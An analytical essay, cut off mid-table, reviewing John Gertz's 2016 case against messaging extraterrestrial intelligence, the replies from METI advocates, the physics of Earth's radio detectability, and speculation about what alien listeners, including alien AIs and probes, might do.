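# John Gertz's Case Against Messaging Extraterrestrials, and the Replies to It

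## Gertz's 2016 paper and the proposal it opposed

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which some astronomers call active SETI, means deliberately sending signals to other stars in the hope that someone will answer. In *Reviewing METI* (2016), a six-page paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, John Gertz examined the arguments for the practice one by one and concluded that nobody should attempt it.

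SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, is mostly listening. Astronomers point radio telescopes at stars and look for signals that nature does not produce. Frank Drake ran the first modern search in 1960, and nobody has yet found a signal that researchers accept as artificial. The search has been limited. Gertz says the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, has covered less than one Milky Way star in 50 million. If the galaxy has 100 to 400 billion stars, that is at most 2,000 to 8,000 stars, and the Institute watched each for only ten minutes.

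The Fermi paradox underlies both practices. It is the puzzle that no one has seen an alien civilisation although the galaxy is old enough for many to have spread. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" at a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, as Williams recounts in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I* (2026). In Gertz's version, a civilisation able to settle planets around its nearest stars might fill the whole galaxy in less than 50 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. There are dozens of proposed explanations, and the dispute over METI is largely about which of them to act on. Transmitting is the way to end the silence if aliens are waiting for an invitation, but it could be a terrible mistake if they are keeping quiet to avoid some danger.

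People have sent messages into space for more than sixty years, rarely and mostly for show. In November 1962 Soviet scientists in Crimea beamed the Morse code for "peace", "Lenin" and "USSR" at Venus, chiefly to test a radar, according to Williams's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* (2026). In 1974 Drake sent a short message from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico towards M13, a star cluster some 29,000 light-years away, and he later told Gertz that he regretted it. In 1983 two Japanese astronomers used a dish at Stanford to send drawings, ending with a toast, to the star Altair for the fifteenth anniversary of a comics magazine; Williams describes the pages in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (2026). The Cosmic Call messages, sent to four stars in 1999 and five more in 2003, were more serious, and they alarmed people. Ukraine's space agency halted the 1999 session after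 the first transmission, according to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), but the other three were eventually sent.

### The rejected proposal

The plan that provoked Gertz came from inside the SETI Institute. Douglas Vakoch and the astronomer Seth Shostak, who both worked there, took a proposal to begin high-power transmissions to the nearest stars to the acting chief executive, Edna Devore. By Gertz's account, Devore alerted the executive board, on which he then sat. It passed the proposal to the full board, which "roundly rejected it". Gertz was involved in these events and wanted the proposal rejected, and he does not give the date of the vote or the board's reasons.

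Vakoch's case for transmitting is simple enough. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Should we be signalling our existence to alien life?*, that there may be many civilisations doing exactly what humans do, all of them listening and none "saying hello". The radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev had called this the SETI paradox: listening is useless if every civilisation listens and none transmits. In February 2015, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Jose, Vakoch suggested using Arecibo to reach stars within about 25 parsecs, or roughly 80 light-years. The messages might ride on the telescope's existing radar work, as The Space Review reported in *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*

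Critics released a public statement just before the session. Members of the SETI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, drafted it, and the signatories included Elon Musk, the science fiction author David Brin and the Berkeley SETI researcher Dan Werthimer. They wrote that it is "impossible to predict whether ETI [extraterrestrial intelligence] will be benign or hostile" and asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message. The statement was much milder than what Gertz wrote a year later. The signatories did not predict that aliens would be dangerous, and they left open the possibility that the discussion would favour sending a message.

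The board's refusal bound only the SETI Institute. In July 2015 Vakoch founded METI International, a San Francisco non-profit that designs and sends interstellar messages. Gertz submitted his paper the following February.

Gertz is not a scientist. He runs Zorro Productions, which owns the rights to Zorro, and is an amateur astronomer who joined the SETI Institute's board and later chaired it. By 2016 he had stepped down as chair and was writing on behalf of a foundation that raises money for SETI research. Most of his arguments need no specialist training, so his background does little to weaken them. His fundraising is still relevant, because he urges people to spend money on listening for signals "rather than waste time and money on METI".

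### What the paper contains

Gertz opens by comparing astronomy with medicine. Medical researchers must submit their experiments to an ethics board, but astronomers face no such review because they normally only observe. METI, however, is an attempt to change what someone else does, with possible consequences for everybody on Earth, so Gertz suggests that astronomers who want to transmit should perhaps face a review too.

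The analogy is a reason for outside review, but it leaves open what the reviewers should conclude, so it supports less than the paper goes on to claim. Ethics boards do approve studies that deliberately infect volunteers, provided that the volunteers consent and doctors can treat the disease. A board takes the decision away from the person who wants to run the experiment, then weighs the likely harm against the likely benefit. The first task carries over to METI without much trouble, but the second is much harder, because a medical board has earlier trials and animal studies to go on and a METI board would have nothing comparable.

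The body of the paper has nine headings. Eight are arguments for METI, and the seventh concerns what METI advocates say about their critics. In Gertz's order, the advocates hold that:

1. Fifty years of listening have found nothing, so it is time to try something else.
2. Aliens may be waiting for Earth to call, as in the zoo hypothesis, on which they know of Earth and deliberately leave it alone.
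3. Aliens can already detect Earth's leakage, the radio energy that escapes from broadcasting and radar, so a message gives nothing away.
4. Any civilisation old enough to hear the message must be peaceful, or it would have destroyed itself.
5. Even a hostile civilisation could do no harm across interstellar distances.
6. No law forbids it.
7. The critics are a handful of malcontents, and their fears are paranoid.
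8. Somebody has to transmit first.
9. Waiting for the world's permission would take too long.

Gertz answers the first of these by pointing out how little searching has been done. He borrows a comparison from Jill Tarter, long the SETI Institute's lead scientist, who said that dipping a glass into the ocean and catching no fish does not show that the ocean is empty. Listening is also improving fast. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner's foundation pledged $100 million over ten years for a search that Gertz expected to be at least a thousand times more powerful than any before it. Shostak himself was predicting a detection within two decades, and Gertz asks why he could not at least wait that long.

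This refutes the claim that listening has failed. It does not fully answer Vakoch's worry, because a better receiver will still detect nothing if nobody is transmitting. But Vakoch said in San Jose that present searches can find only signals stronger than Earth's own leakage, and that this "would change in about two or three centuries". By his own estimate, listeners would eventually be able to find civilisations that never meant to send a signal. The argument for transmitting is then that it would save time, which is weaker than the argument that contact depends on it.

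After the nine headings, Gertz adds a short section on method, in which he complains that the advocates have no plan for receiving a reply. He then concludes that METI is "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". A reviewer can accept some of these charges and reject others. "Unscientific" rests mainly on the missing plan, and Gertz concedes that a project with such a plan "would qualify as actual science". "Unethical" rests largely on the absence of consent, and would stand even if the danger turned out to be slight.

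### Paranoia and religion

Neither side has been polite about the other. In a 2015 newspaper article that Gertz quotes, Shostak attributed the critics' position to "paranoia based on nothing more than conjecture". He had earlier written of "paranoia of a rare sort" in *It's Too Late to Worry That the Aliens Will Find Us*. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, accused the critics of xenophobia. More recently, *How Stephen Hawking Got It Wrong* traced the fear of METI to cognitive biases and, in part, to a horror film.

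Critics of METI have been as harsh as its supporters. Brin wrote on Centauri Dreams (2013), a website about interstellar flight, that he and three others had resigned from international SETI commissions over behaviour of an "increasingly cult-like quality". Gertz calls METI a religion and says its believers assume aliens are all-knowing (they have noticed Earth), all-good (they will be kind) and all-powerful (they will get a reply through even though nobody has arranged to receive one). He also compares METI to Russian roulette played "without even knowing how many bullets are in the chamber". Some exchanges were gentler. Lori Marino, later an adviser to METI International, wrote in Kimmela's *Active SETI* (2015) that she respected the signatories, many of them colleagues, but found it ironic that humans, of all species, should worry about visitors coming to wreck the planet.

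All of this is about motives. A frightened person can be right about a danger, and so can a calm one who denies it.

Gertz also invites readers to compare the two camps "for eminence". He lists Stephen Hawking, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Carl Sagan and Musk among the critics, and sets them against the members of METI International. The list is a fair answer to Shostak, who had described the 2015 statement as the work of "a small consortium of academics", but it is not evidence about the risk. An expert's opinion deserves extra weight when the expert has seen relevant data, or has made similar judgements before and learned from the results. No one has done either with aliens. Hawking's expertise on black holes gave him no special information about what a distant civilisation would do with a radio message.

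Gertz ought to agree, since he tells readers in his conclusion to demand the data set behind any confident claim about aliens, and adds that none exists. In a later book, *Reinventing SETI* (2025), he calls two leading SETI scientists who disagree about the chance of a detection "equally qualified" and "equally in the dark".

The lists are also less clear-cut than Gertz suggests. Drake appears among the opponents, but Gertz reports him objecting that METI wastes time and money, not that it is dangerous. The physicist Paul Davies is on Gertz's list of signatories, but he is also among the METI International names that a sceptical journalist admired in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017). Head counts are also very weak evidence of what is out there. Werthimer said, in a remark NASA Watch reproduced, that 98 per cent of astronomers and SETI researchers think METI potentially dangerous. If accurate,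 that would show that METI is unpopular in the profession, which may bear on whether a small group should go ahead alone.

### Since 2016

Despite Gertz's paper, METI International and its partners sent coded messages from an antenna in Tromsø, Norway, on 16, 17 and 18 October 2017, GeekWire reported. The messages were aimed at Luyten's Star, a red dwarf 12.36 light-years away with two known planets, and they included music and mathematics lessons, according to Scientific American's *Interstellar Message Beamed to Nearby Exoplanet*. The signal will arrive in early 2030.

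Arecibo, the instrument at the centre of the original proposal, collapsed in 2020, so a proposal today would need a different transmitter. Message design has continued. In 2022, Jonathan Jiang and colleagues published an updated version of the Arecibo message, based largely on the 2003 Cosmic Call, according to Scientific American.

Gertz's opposition to METI has hardened. In *Reinventing SETI* (Oxford University Press, August 2025), he titled a chapter "METI: beyond folly to the stupid, arrogant, delusional, and downright dangerous", and in it he called METI, among other things, "quasi-religious, cultic" and illegal. The claim that it is illegal is odd, since he conceded in 2016 that METI was legal, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, still finds no policy that guides or limits transmissions. He has also become less enthusiastic about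 radio searches, whose rapid progress was one of his main reasons for waiting, and now wants astronomers to look for alien probes in the solar system. The case for patience still holds, because looking for probes reveals no more than listening does, but it can no longer depend as much on the promise of better radio telescopes.

*The Space Review*'s reviewer called the METI chapter of *Reinventing SETI* "almost angry", quoted its string of insults and answered "Got it", but did not examine its argument against METI. His substantive complaints were that Gertz's figure of $70 billion a year for world spending on space science was far too high, and that it was inconsistent to dismiss radio searches while praising Milner's.

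Recent transmissions have been ceremonial. On 31 May 2025, the European Space Agency broadcast a live performance of *The Blue Danube* from a deep-space antenna in Spain. ESA (2025) called it a "symbolic gesture", and the signal passed the Voyager 1 spacecraft about 23 hours later. HUMANS, a project developed by MIT researchers, plans to broadcast recorded voices to deep space on 5 September 2027, according to Powerhouse, the Sydney museum presenting it. More than 1,700 people had contributed by February 2026. The project's leader, Maya Nasr, said in *Last chance for Australians to send message to the universe* (2026) that she wants it to be "an inward reflection of who we are". Neither project seeks a reply from a chosen star, the goal that Vakoch and Shostak supported and Gertz opposed.

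Someone will probably propose sending such a message again. A reviewer would do well to begin with the physics, asking how much the signal would add to what a distant observer can already detect of Earth and whether the senders could receive a reply. If the signal would add something, the next questions are who might hear it and what they could do. If nobody can quantify the danger, the remaining questions are what rule should guide the decision and who has the right to make it.

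## How visible Earth already is, and whether a reply could be received

METI advocates tell people who worry about revealing Earth that it is already too late. Shostak and Vakoch have both argued that a civilisation with somewhat better equipment than ours could already detect Earth's radio leakage. *Whispering At The Stars* (Benford 2017) quotes Shostak's joke that the Klingons would rather hear music than the radar at San Francisco airport. *Rationale for METI* (Zaitsev 2011) argues that any civilisation able to travel here would have noticed the oxygen in Earth's air long ago and kept watching.

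Gertz replies that leakage is weak, little of it points at nearby stars, and it is fading as television moves to cable and the internet. Signals that left Earth in 1930 had passed about 7,000 stars by the time he wrote, but he says even Arecibo could not have picked up Earth's television from the nearest of them. He also doubts that the advocates believe their own claim, because they asked to use Arecibo, whose beam was about 100,000 times stronger than the leakage. They said astronomers need practice with the transmitter in case humanity has to answer a signal. Gertz replies that they could practise on a distant galaxy, away from the Milky Way's stars.

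### What a stronger beam adds

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If P is the effective radiated power (the power an all-directions transmitter would need to deliver an equally strong signal), each square metre at distance d receives P/(4πd²). A given receiver's maximum detection range therefore grows with the square root of P, so 100,000 times the power reaches about 316 times as far. Gertz's comparison with Drake's 1974 message to M13, which is 29,000 light-years away, is based on the same law. A star at 29 light-years is a thousand times closer, so the same transmission would arrive there a million times stronger.

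The extra range exists only inside the beam. If the whole factor of 100,000 came from concentrating the same power into a narrower cone, the cone would cover a 100,000th of the sky and reach 316 times as far as the leakage. It would therefore fill only 316 times as much space. The beam makes Earth much easier to detect from the star it is aimed at, but it usually makes no difference for a star picked at random.

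Detection also depends on bandwidth, because a receiver takes in less noise with a signal that occupies a narrow range of frequencies. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) gives Arecibo's radar an effective power of 20 trillion watts and the world's mobile-phone masts a combined 4 billion. Detection range grows with the square root of power, so this 5,000-fold difference alone would make the radar detectable about 71 times farther away, but their detection ranges differ by a factor of 3,000. Gertz's figure, if anything, understates the gap.

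### Who could detect Earth today

Sheikh and colleagues asked from how far away copies of Earth's instruments, including a few still in development, could detect Earth's technology.

| Sign of technology | Range in light-years | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo's radar | 12,000 | Narrow beam, used briefly |
| Links to distant spacecraft | 65 (Sheikh and colleagues) | Narrow beams, mostly towards other planets |
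| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 | All directions |
| Mobile-phone masts | 4.0 | Most directions, varying as Earth turns |
| City lights | 0.036 | All directions, from the night side |

The figure for spacecraft links is unreliable. It assumes an effective power of 965 million watts for a 400-kilowatt transmitter, but the antenna gain given in Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, implies about 400 billion watts for an ordinary 20-kilowatt link. The assumed power should probably be 965 billion watts, which would raise the range to about 2,000 light-years. But Sheikh and colleagues also assume a signal only a hundredth of a hertz wide, which suits radar better than a data link. Fan and colleagues assumed a width of one kilohertz, a 100-metre telescope and half an hour of observing, and got a range of about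 23 light-years. There are 128 known star or brown dwarf systems within that distance.

They also went through 20 years of schedules for NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas used to communicate with distant spacecraft, to see where the beams had gone. An average direction in the sky receives 0.65 minutes of transmission a year. The beams cluster near the ecliptic, the plane in which the planets orbit. They had covered 84 per cent of the sky within five degrees of the ecliptic at least once, but less than 3 per cent of the rest. An observer who saw Earth and Mars almost in line would have had a 77 per cent chance of catching a transmission. Luyten's Star, the target of the 2017 message, is about 16 degrees from the ecliptic, so NASA's transmissions had probably missed it.

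One recent result would help the advocates much more. In the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025), Ramiro Caisse Saide and Michael Garrett report that the world's airport radars together emit 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, and that a telescope like the one at Green Bank could detect them from 200 light-years. These radars sweep the horizon all day, so their emissions are leakage in the full sense. But the results are preliminary, and the total is a hundred times the effective power of Arecibo's beam, which is surprisingly high for aircraft radar. Sheikh and colleagues rate aircraft radar below spacecraft links. Benford says nobody could detect San Francisco's radar beyond the Moon, though he means a single radar and shows no calculation. Until a full paper explains how the radars' powers add up, the 200 light-year estimate is a weak basis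 for approving a transmission.

Television leakage is fading, but other sources are growing, so Gertz's claim that Earth is growing quieter is too simple. In 1978 the most detectable leakage came from military radar and television. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) adds mobile towers, which barely existed then. Fan and colleagues found four times as much transmission directly away from the Sun in 2022–2024 as over the whole 20 years, probably because of the James Webb Space Telescope.

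The calculations mostly support Gertz on everyday leakage, though airport radar remains an open question. The advocates are right that Earth has sent out beams a distant observer could detect, but each one covers very little sky for a very short time. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) similarly describes the probability of detecting another civilisation's accidental transmissions as small.

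### Asteroid radar

Radar astronomers bounce powerful beams off asteroids and planets, and most of the energy continues into space. The UCLA paper's author has transmitted for more than 85 hours over about 20 years, at 450 kilowatts from a 70-metre antenna. At the gain Fan and colleagues give for such a dish, the effective power is roughly 10 trillion watts, about half of Arecibo's. So Earth still had at least one transmitter that could send a strong message after Arecibo collapsed.

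Zaitsev (2008), in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, argued that anyone afraid of METI should ban radar astronomy first. He counted about 1,400 sets of radar transmissions and 16 sets of messages. The radar transmissions had covered 2,000 times as much sky and lasted 500 times as long in total. He multiplied these two ratios and concluded that aliens were a million times more likely to detect the radar than the messages.

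Multiplying the two factors is a mistake because it counts the same transmissions twice. A beam falls on one small patch of sky at a time, so the chance that it is on a random star at a random moment depends on the total transmitting time, which gives a factor of about 500 if the beams are of similar width. The chance that a random star has ever been in a beam depends on the area covered, which gives a factor of 2,000.

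Even a factor of 500 would be a good argument if people sent messages in random directions. Gertz answers that senders aim their messages at nearby stars, whereas radar hits such stars only by accident. Zaitsev later called the two kinds of transmission "absolutely equivalent", since dangerous aliens may live anywhere. But senders choose their targets because they think a listener is more likely there, and because signals are stronger when they reach nearby stars.

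To reduce the accidental exposure, Gertz proposes that operators mute the radar whenever an asteroid passes in front of a nearby star or crosses the plane of the Milky Way. In *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), a defence of METI, Cortellesi objects that this would waste valuable telescope time and that Gertz's later cutoff of 1,000 light-years is arbitrary. The amount of time lost depends almost entirely on the cutoff. By Zaitsev's figures, one beam covers about a 20-millionth of the sky. Gertz's 7,000 stars lie within about 86 light-years, and a randomly pointed beam would contain one of them about once in 3,000 tries, so muting for those would take almost no telescope time. At the same density, there would be some 11 million stars within 1,000 light-years, and the operators would have to switch off about two-fifths of the time, which is far too much for a programme that tracks dangerous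 asteroids.

### Better telescopes, and signs of life

All these ranges assume receivers like Earth's, and an older civilisation might have much better ones. METI advocates suggest that it could use its own star as a lens. A star's gravity bends passing radio waves towards a focus, which for a star like the Sun begins at about 550 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A telescope there, with the star directly between it and Earth, would be extremely sensitive.

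Gertz grants that such a telescope could detect leakage, but thinks it would almost never point at Earth. An object 550 astronomical units from the Sun takes about 13,000 years to complete an orbit. In that time, the telescope could examine only a strip of sky 3 or 4 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If the strip happened to cross Earth, Earth would be in view for about two weeks per orbit. Gertz concludes that aliens would need many millions of these telescopes to monitor Earth reliably.

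This argument works against a telescope that surveys the sky blindly. Astronomers already interested in Earth would instead hold their telescope in place on the far side of their star from Earth. At 550 astronomical units, the pull of a Sun-like star is so weak that a spacecraft could cancel it by changing its speed by about 0.6 metres per second each year. One telescope could then replace Gertz's millions. His argument therefore depends on whether anything would have drawn their attention to Earth.

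Cortellesi says that Earth would be detectable even without deliberate messages. Life has been altering the atmosphere for most of the planet's history, and industry has added pollution and city lights. He places all of these on one continuum with radio leakage and deliberate messages, with differences "of degree, not kind". Observers who could see Earth cross the face of the Sun could have detected its biosphere billions of years ago, according to *The Search for Technosignatures*.

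Oxygen is a sign of life, but it built up in the air more than two billion years before anyone invented radio. An astronomer who found it would have reason to watch Earth, but no reason to think that anyone there could answer. The signs of industry that Cortellesi lists are much fainter. Sheikh and colleagues' detection range of 5.7 light-years for nitrogen dioxide assumes the peak level of 1980, two to three times the present one, and 300 hours on a space telescope that NASA has yet to build. City lights would be undetectable from even the nearest star. Better instruments would extend these ranges, but a civilisation 300 light-years away would still see Earth as it was before the industrial revolution, because the light reaching it left Earth 300 years ago.

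Cortellesi thinks that, to be consistent, critics of METI should also demand darker cities and cleaner air. This does not follow, because those measures would be enormously expensive and hide very little, while not sending a message gives up only the chance of a reply. He also concedes that METI is "the only component of Earth's astrobiological signaling that is entirely under our control", which is a good reason to judge it separately.

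### If aliens already know about Earth

In response to advocates who say Earth is already visible, Gertz argues that if aliens have detected its broadcasts, humanity has in effect already sent its message and should be listening harder for the answer. If they have not, a powerful transmission would expose Earth to them for the first time.

Gertz leaves out the possibility that aliens who overhear Earth may be waiting for an invitation, as someone who overhears a conversation might before joining in. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) considers aliens who listen and stay silent, and proposes sending them an explicit invitation. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that a message is "a signal of intent", while undirected emissions are not. METI could therefore have a purpose even if every civilisation nearby knew about Earth, and Gertz is wrong to say that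 it would be pointless.

But this defence means the advocates can no longer say that a message makes no difference, since an invitation is worth sending only if it might change what the aliens do. It also removes their reason for wanting a powerful transmitter. If aliens are already picking up Earth's leakage, they would find an invitation in ordinary radio and television broadcasts, which is where the 2015 proposal would put it.

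### Messages too faint to read

The transmissions sent so far have been weak. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, analysed the 1999 Cosmic Call, which went to stars between 32 and 70 light-years away. To read the message, a receiver must pick out each bit from the noise. A receiver that adds up the energy over several hours can detect a much weaker signal, but loses the content. A 70-metre dish like the one that sent the Cosmic Call could read its slower version from 3 light-years away and detect it from 108. An array on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, could read it from 19 light-years and detect it from 648, so neither receiver could read the message at the target stars.

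Benford estimated that the 2017 message to Luyten's Star was ten times weaker again, with about a hundredth of Arecibo's effective power. He concluded that telescopes like Earth's could not read it from 12.4 light-years away, and that even detecting its energy might take a larger telescope than any on Earth. His earlier method supports only the first conclusion. Applied to the 2017 signal and its 33-minute length, it gives a maximum distance of 14 to 20 light-years for detection with a 70-metre dish, if the transmitter ran at its full two megawatts. Aliens at Luyten's Star with such a dish pointed at Earth might therefore recognize the signal as artificial but be unable to read it.

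That is bad for both sides of the debate, since Earth becomes somewhat more exposed with little prospect of a conversation. Billingham and Benford asked senders to publish the power, frequency, bandwidth and coding of every transmission, so that others could work out its range. Cortellesi supports the idea. A reviewer could require this disclosure before considering a proposal.

### Has listening failed?

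Researchers have quantified Gertz's point that the search has barely begun. They describe everything there is to search as a "cosmic haystack", an imaginary volume with dimensions such as direction, frequency, sensitivity and time. Tarter estimated in 2010 that between 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it had been searched, as set out in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019). If the haystack were the world's oceans, that would be between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres. The range is so wide because nobody knows how long an alien transmitter would last, and Tarter allowed for anything from 100 years to 3 billion. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) defines the haystack differently and compares the share searched to a large hot tub or a small swimming pool of water from the oceans. Gertz's drinking glass falls within Tarter's range.

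There has been a lot of searching since 2016, but the fraction of the haystack covered is still tiny. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (2026), on the programme that Milner funded, cites many searches, including one of 1,327 nearby stars. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) describes a campaign with the Allen Telescope Array in California that should eventually cover between 5 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, about as much as that telescope's largest earlier survey. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) gives two estimates of the fraction covered by all searches up to then, the higher being about 10⁻¹⁸. The whole new campaign would add between 0.5 and 3 per cent to that higher figure.

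These fractions can mislead too, because they count every frequency and every degree of faintness as equally worth searching. If a nearby star had a strong beacon, astronomers would be more likely to have noticed it than the ocean comparison suggests.

Messaging has been tried much less than listening. Cortellesi counts 16 messages to 26 targets. If astronomers can learn little from the silence of thousands of stars, they would learn even less from the silence of 26, and it would be harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody lives there, or nobody was listening, or somebody heard and preferred not to answer. Cortellesi defends METI as science because it prompts signals that listeners would otherwise have to wait for, but it can do this only if the message is strong enough to be detected when it arrives. Billingham and Benford estimated that a beacon able to reach 1,000 light-years would cost $1.2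 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously. They thought spending the same money on listening would give astronomers a better chance of a detection.

### Waiting for an answer

A message to a star 29 light-years away cannot bring a reply for 58 years. Gertz faults the advocates for having no plan to receive one. He points out that a single telescope would not be enough, because the star is below its horizon for part of each day. Listening would also have to continue for years after the first possible date, since the aliens might need time to decode the message and debate their answer.

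Gertz sketches a proper messaging plan. Four radio telescopes, spaced evenly around the globe, would send four messages every five years, starting with the nearest stars and moving out five light-years each time. The senders would listen to each star for ten years. Gertz says replies would arrive at ten-year intervals, so over a century the senders would transmit about 80 messages and receive at most 40 replies.

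The figure of 80 messages is correct, but the number of replies is wrong. Each batch leaves five years after the one before and has a round trip ten years longer, so the earliest replies arrive fifteen years apart. If the first stars were five light-years away, replies could arrive from years 10, 25, 40 and every fifteen years after that. Seven batches could be answered within the century, giving at most 28 replies. The last batch would leave in year 95 for stars 100 light-years away, and its earliest reply would arrive in year 295. The plan still works, since the ten-year watches fit into the fifteen-year gaps, but it needs an organisation that can last three centuries.

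Cortellesi admits that the advocates have no coherent plan, and partly blames the critics for keeping them from using the large telescopes. He mainly argues that the delay before any reply leaves decades to build the receivers. He adds that looking for a reply is easier than an ordinary search because astronomers know which patch of sky to watch and when to start. This answers Gertz's demand that the senders reserve Arecibo or its equivalent in advance. Arecibo lasted only four years after that demand, so reserving it would have been useless.

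Somebody will have to keep the records, hold the money and book the telescopes long after the senders have retired or died, and the senders can arrange now who will be responsible. Cortellesi recommends "a concerted plan" for specific targets and their replies, so he and Gertz want much the same thing here. The 2017 message to Luyten's Star will be an early test, with the first possible reply reaching Earth in mid-2042.

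## What an alien listener might be, and what it could do

Anyone who hears a message from Earth has probably had radio for far longer than humans have. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on deterrence between civilisations, cites an estimate that the median rocky planet in the galaxy is 1.8 billion years older than Earth. A listener picked at random is therefore very unlikely to have had radio for only about a century, as we have. Gertz calls this close to a law of SETI and says that the METI advocates accept it. The two sides disagree about whether great age makes a civilisation safe to talk to.

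### Do only the peaceful survive?

Advocates of messaging argue that any species that lasts long enough to hear from Earth must be peaceful. They reason that a technological species learns to build nuclear weapons, or something worse, early in its development, and that the aggressive ones soon destroy themselves.

Gertz answers with the example of dolphins, which are sociable with each other and perhaps harmless to humans, but "vicious and heartless killers" from a squid's point of view. In *Reinventing SETI* he adds a biological argument. Genes spread when animals help relatives who carry the same genes, so an animal will risk a great deal for its offspring, less for a cousin and nothing for a stranger. Nations extend this loyalty by persuading their citizens that they are one family, but few people extend it to all of humanity. Aliens would have no relatives on Earth, so they would lack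 this reason to care about us.

The dolphins show that a species can be kind to its own members and still kill other animals, but not how common this is. They also kill squid for food, a motive that Gertz himself rules out for aliens. Human empires are a closer comparison, because many kept the peace at home while conquering their neighbours.

A more basic weakness in the advocates' argument is that self-destruction eliminates only civilisations that turn their weapons on themselves. Some of the survivors may be gentle, but others may have survived because one faction conquered the rest, or because they had settled several planets before their worst war. Neither history gives them a reason to spare strangers. Selection would favour restraint towards outsiders only if attacking them also endangered the attacker, which is a separate claim. Cortellesi, who defends METI, finds the argument somewhat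 persuasive but calls it "absolutely no guarantee of anything".

A peaceful civilisation might also attack out of fear for its own security. Gertz imagines aliens receiving Earth's message and deciding, "Let's snuff them before they snuff us!" Korhonen describes a human precedent from 1954, when a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States.

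The arguments for expecting hostility are no better. Shostak has suggested that any aliens who came here would be aggressive, as the Spaniards who reached the Incas were. That may be true of travellers, but a civilisation could answer a radio message without travelling. Wright, Huston and colleagues (2024) report in *SETI in 2022* that Caballero used humanity's record of warfare in 2022 to estimate how common hostile civilisations are, and that Taylor published a rebuttal of the method. Such an estimate is unreliable because we cannot tell from one species how typical it is.

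### If AI has replaced the aliens

The listener may be an AI. SETI writers, including Shostak in *Confessions of an Alien Hunter* (2009), have often speculated that a technological species would soon turn itself into one. Gertz asks whether the builders would program altruism into these machines and, if so, whether the machines would program it into their own descendants, which might evolve very quickly. Later generations might be so advanced that "we could understand virtually nothing about their motivations". In *ET Probes* (2016), he imagines the builders uploading their consciousness into an AI that then copies itself and evolves in a "non-Darwinian fashion".

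This is a good objection to the peaceful-survivor argument. Even if the builders were altruistic, their machines would be too only if every generation passed altruism on. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that altruism survived would be about 37 per cent after 100 generations and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. These numbers are only an illustration. The true chance could be much higher, because a machine that cared about others would have a reason to build successors that cared too, and it might be able to check that they did.

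A single AI running a whole civilisation has no rivals at home, so the fact that it has not destroyed itself is no evidence that it can live peacefully with anyone. The advocates therefore can't extend their argument about survival to such a machine. If there are many machines and they copy themselves, their character may change without anyone intending it. Wright and colleagues describe a paper in which Chen and others argued that a highly successful mutation among self-replicating probes would replace the earlier versions. The probes that spread best would become the most common, even if their builders had wanted something different.

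Gertz's argument weakens the case for trusting alien machines, but it gives no reason to expect them to attack. If human motives are no guide to theirs, we have no more reason to predict hatred than kindness. They might even lack the tribal feeling that Gertz traces to genes. In *Reinventing SETI* he worries more about indifference, suggesting that AI probes may care less about humans than humans care about cockroaches or weeds. But an indifferent AI would mostly be a danger to humans if they were in its way, and one many light-years away has no obvious reason to come here.

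### Probes that may already be here

Gertz now thinks such machines may be much closer than the stars. In *ET Probes* he argued that aliens would rather send robotic spacecraft than signals. Sending a probe takes fewer resources than running a transmitter for millions of years, and the probe may outlast its makers and need not reveal where they live. He later proposed, for example in *The Search for Deliberate Interstellar SETI Signals May Be Futile* (2021), that a network of relay stations links the probes.

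In *Strategies for the Detection of ET Probes Within Our Own Solar System*, Gertz (2021) suggests that permanent probes may have arrived 100 million years ago. They might be silent because they are still learning human languages or waiting for orders. If a probe began reporting Earth's broadcasts in 1920 to a base 100 light-years away, instructions could not reach it before 2120. *Reinventing SETI* presents a more frightening version, in which AI probes may be watching the nightly news and deciding whether to talk to humanity or destroy it.

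Nobody has found a probe, though few people have looked. Gertz's case against METI weakens as his hypothesis becomes more likely, because a probe in the solar system could pick up ordinary broadcasts. He admits that it would be "useless to try to conceal" human technology from it. Its network would spread the news at the speed of light, so members within about 100 light-years could already know. *ET Probes* also says that probes might be sent to destroy Earth as soon as they detect artificial radio. Those would have detected radio long ago, so a deliberate message would make no difference to them either.

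A message could still alert civilisations that are outside the network, or too far away for the news to have reached them. Gertz's opposition to interstellar messages makes sense only if he also takes those listeners seriously. In 2021 he proposed a compromise that would allow messages to objects in the solar system and ban messages to the stars. Even an answer from Pluto would arrive overnight, so the senders could wait for it themselves. He adds that a probe might be "frightened" to learn that someone had found it, and might lash out. This prediction is odd, because he also thinks an advanced AI's motives would be almost unintelligible.

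### What the silence could mean

Several explanations of the Fermi paradox have very different consequences for METI.

| Explanation of the silence | Likely effect of a message |
|---|---|
| Nobody is there | None |
| Interstellar travel is too hard | Perhaps a reply, with little danger of a visit |
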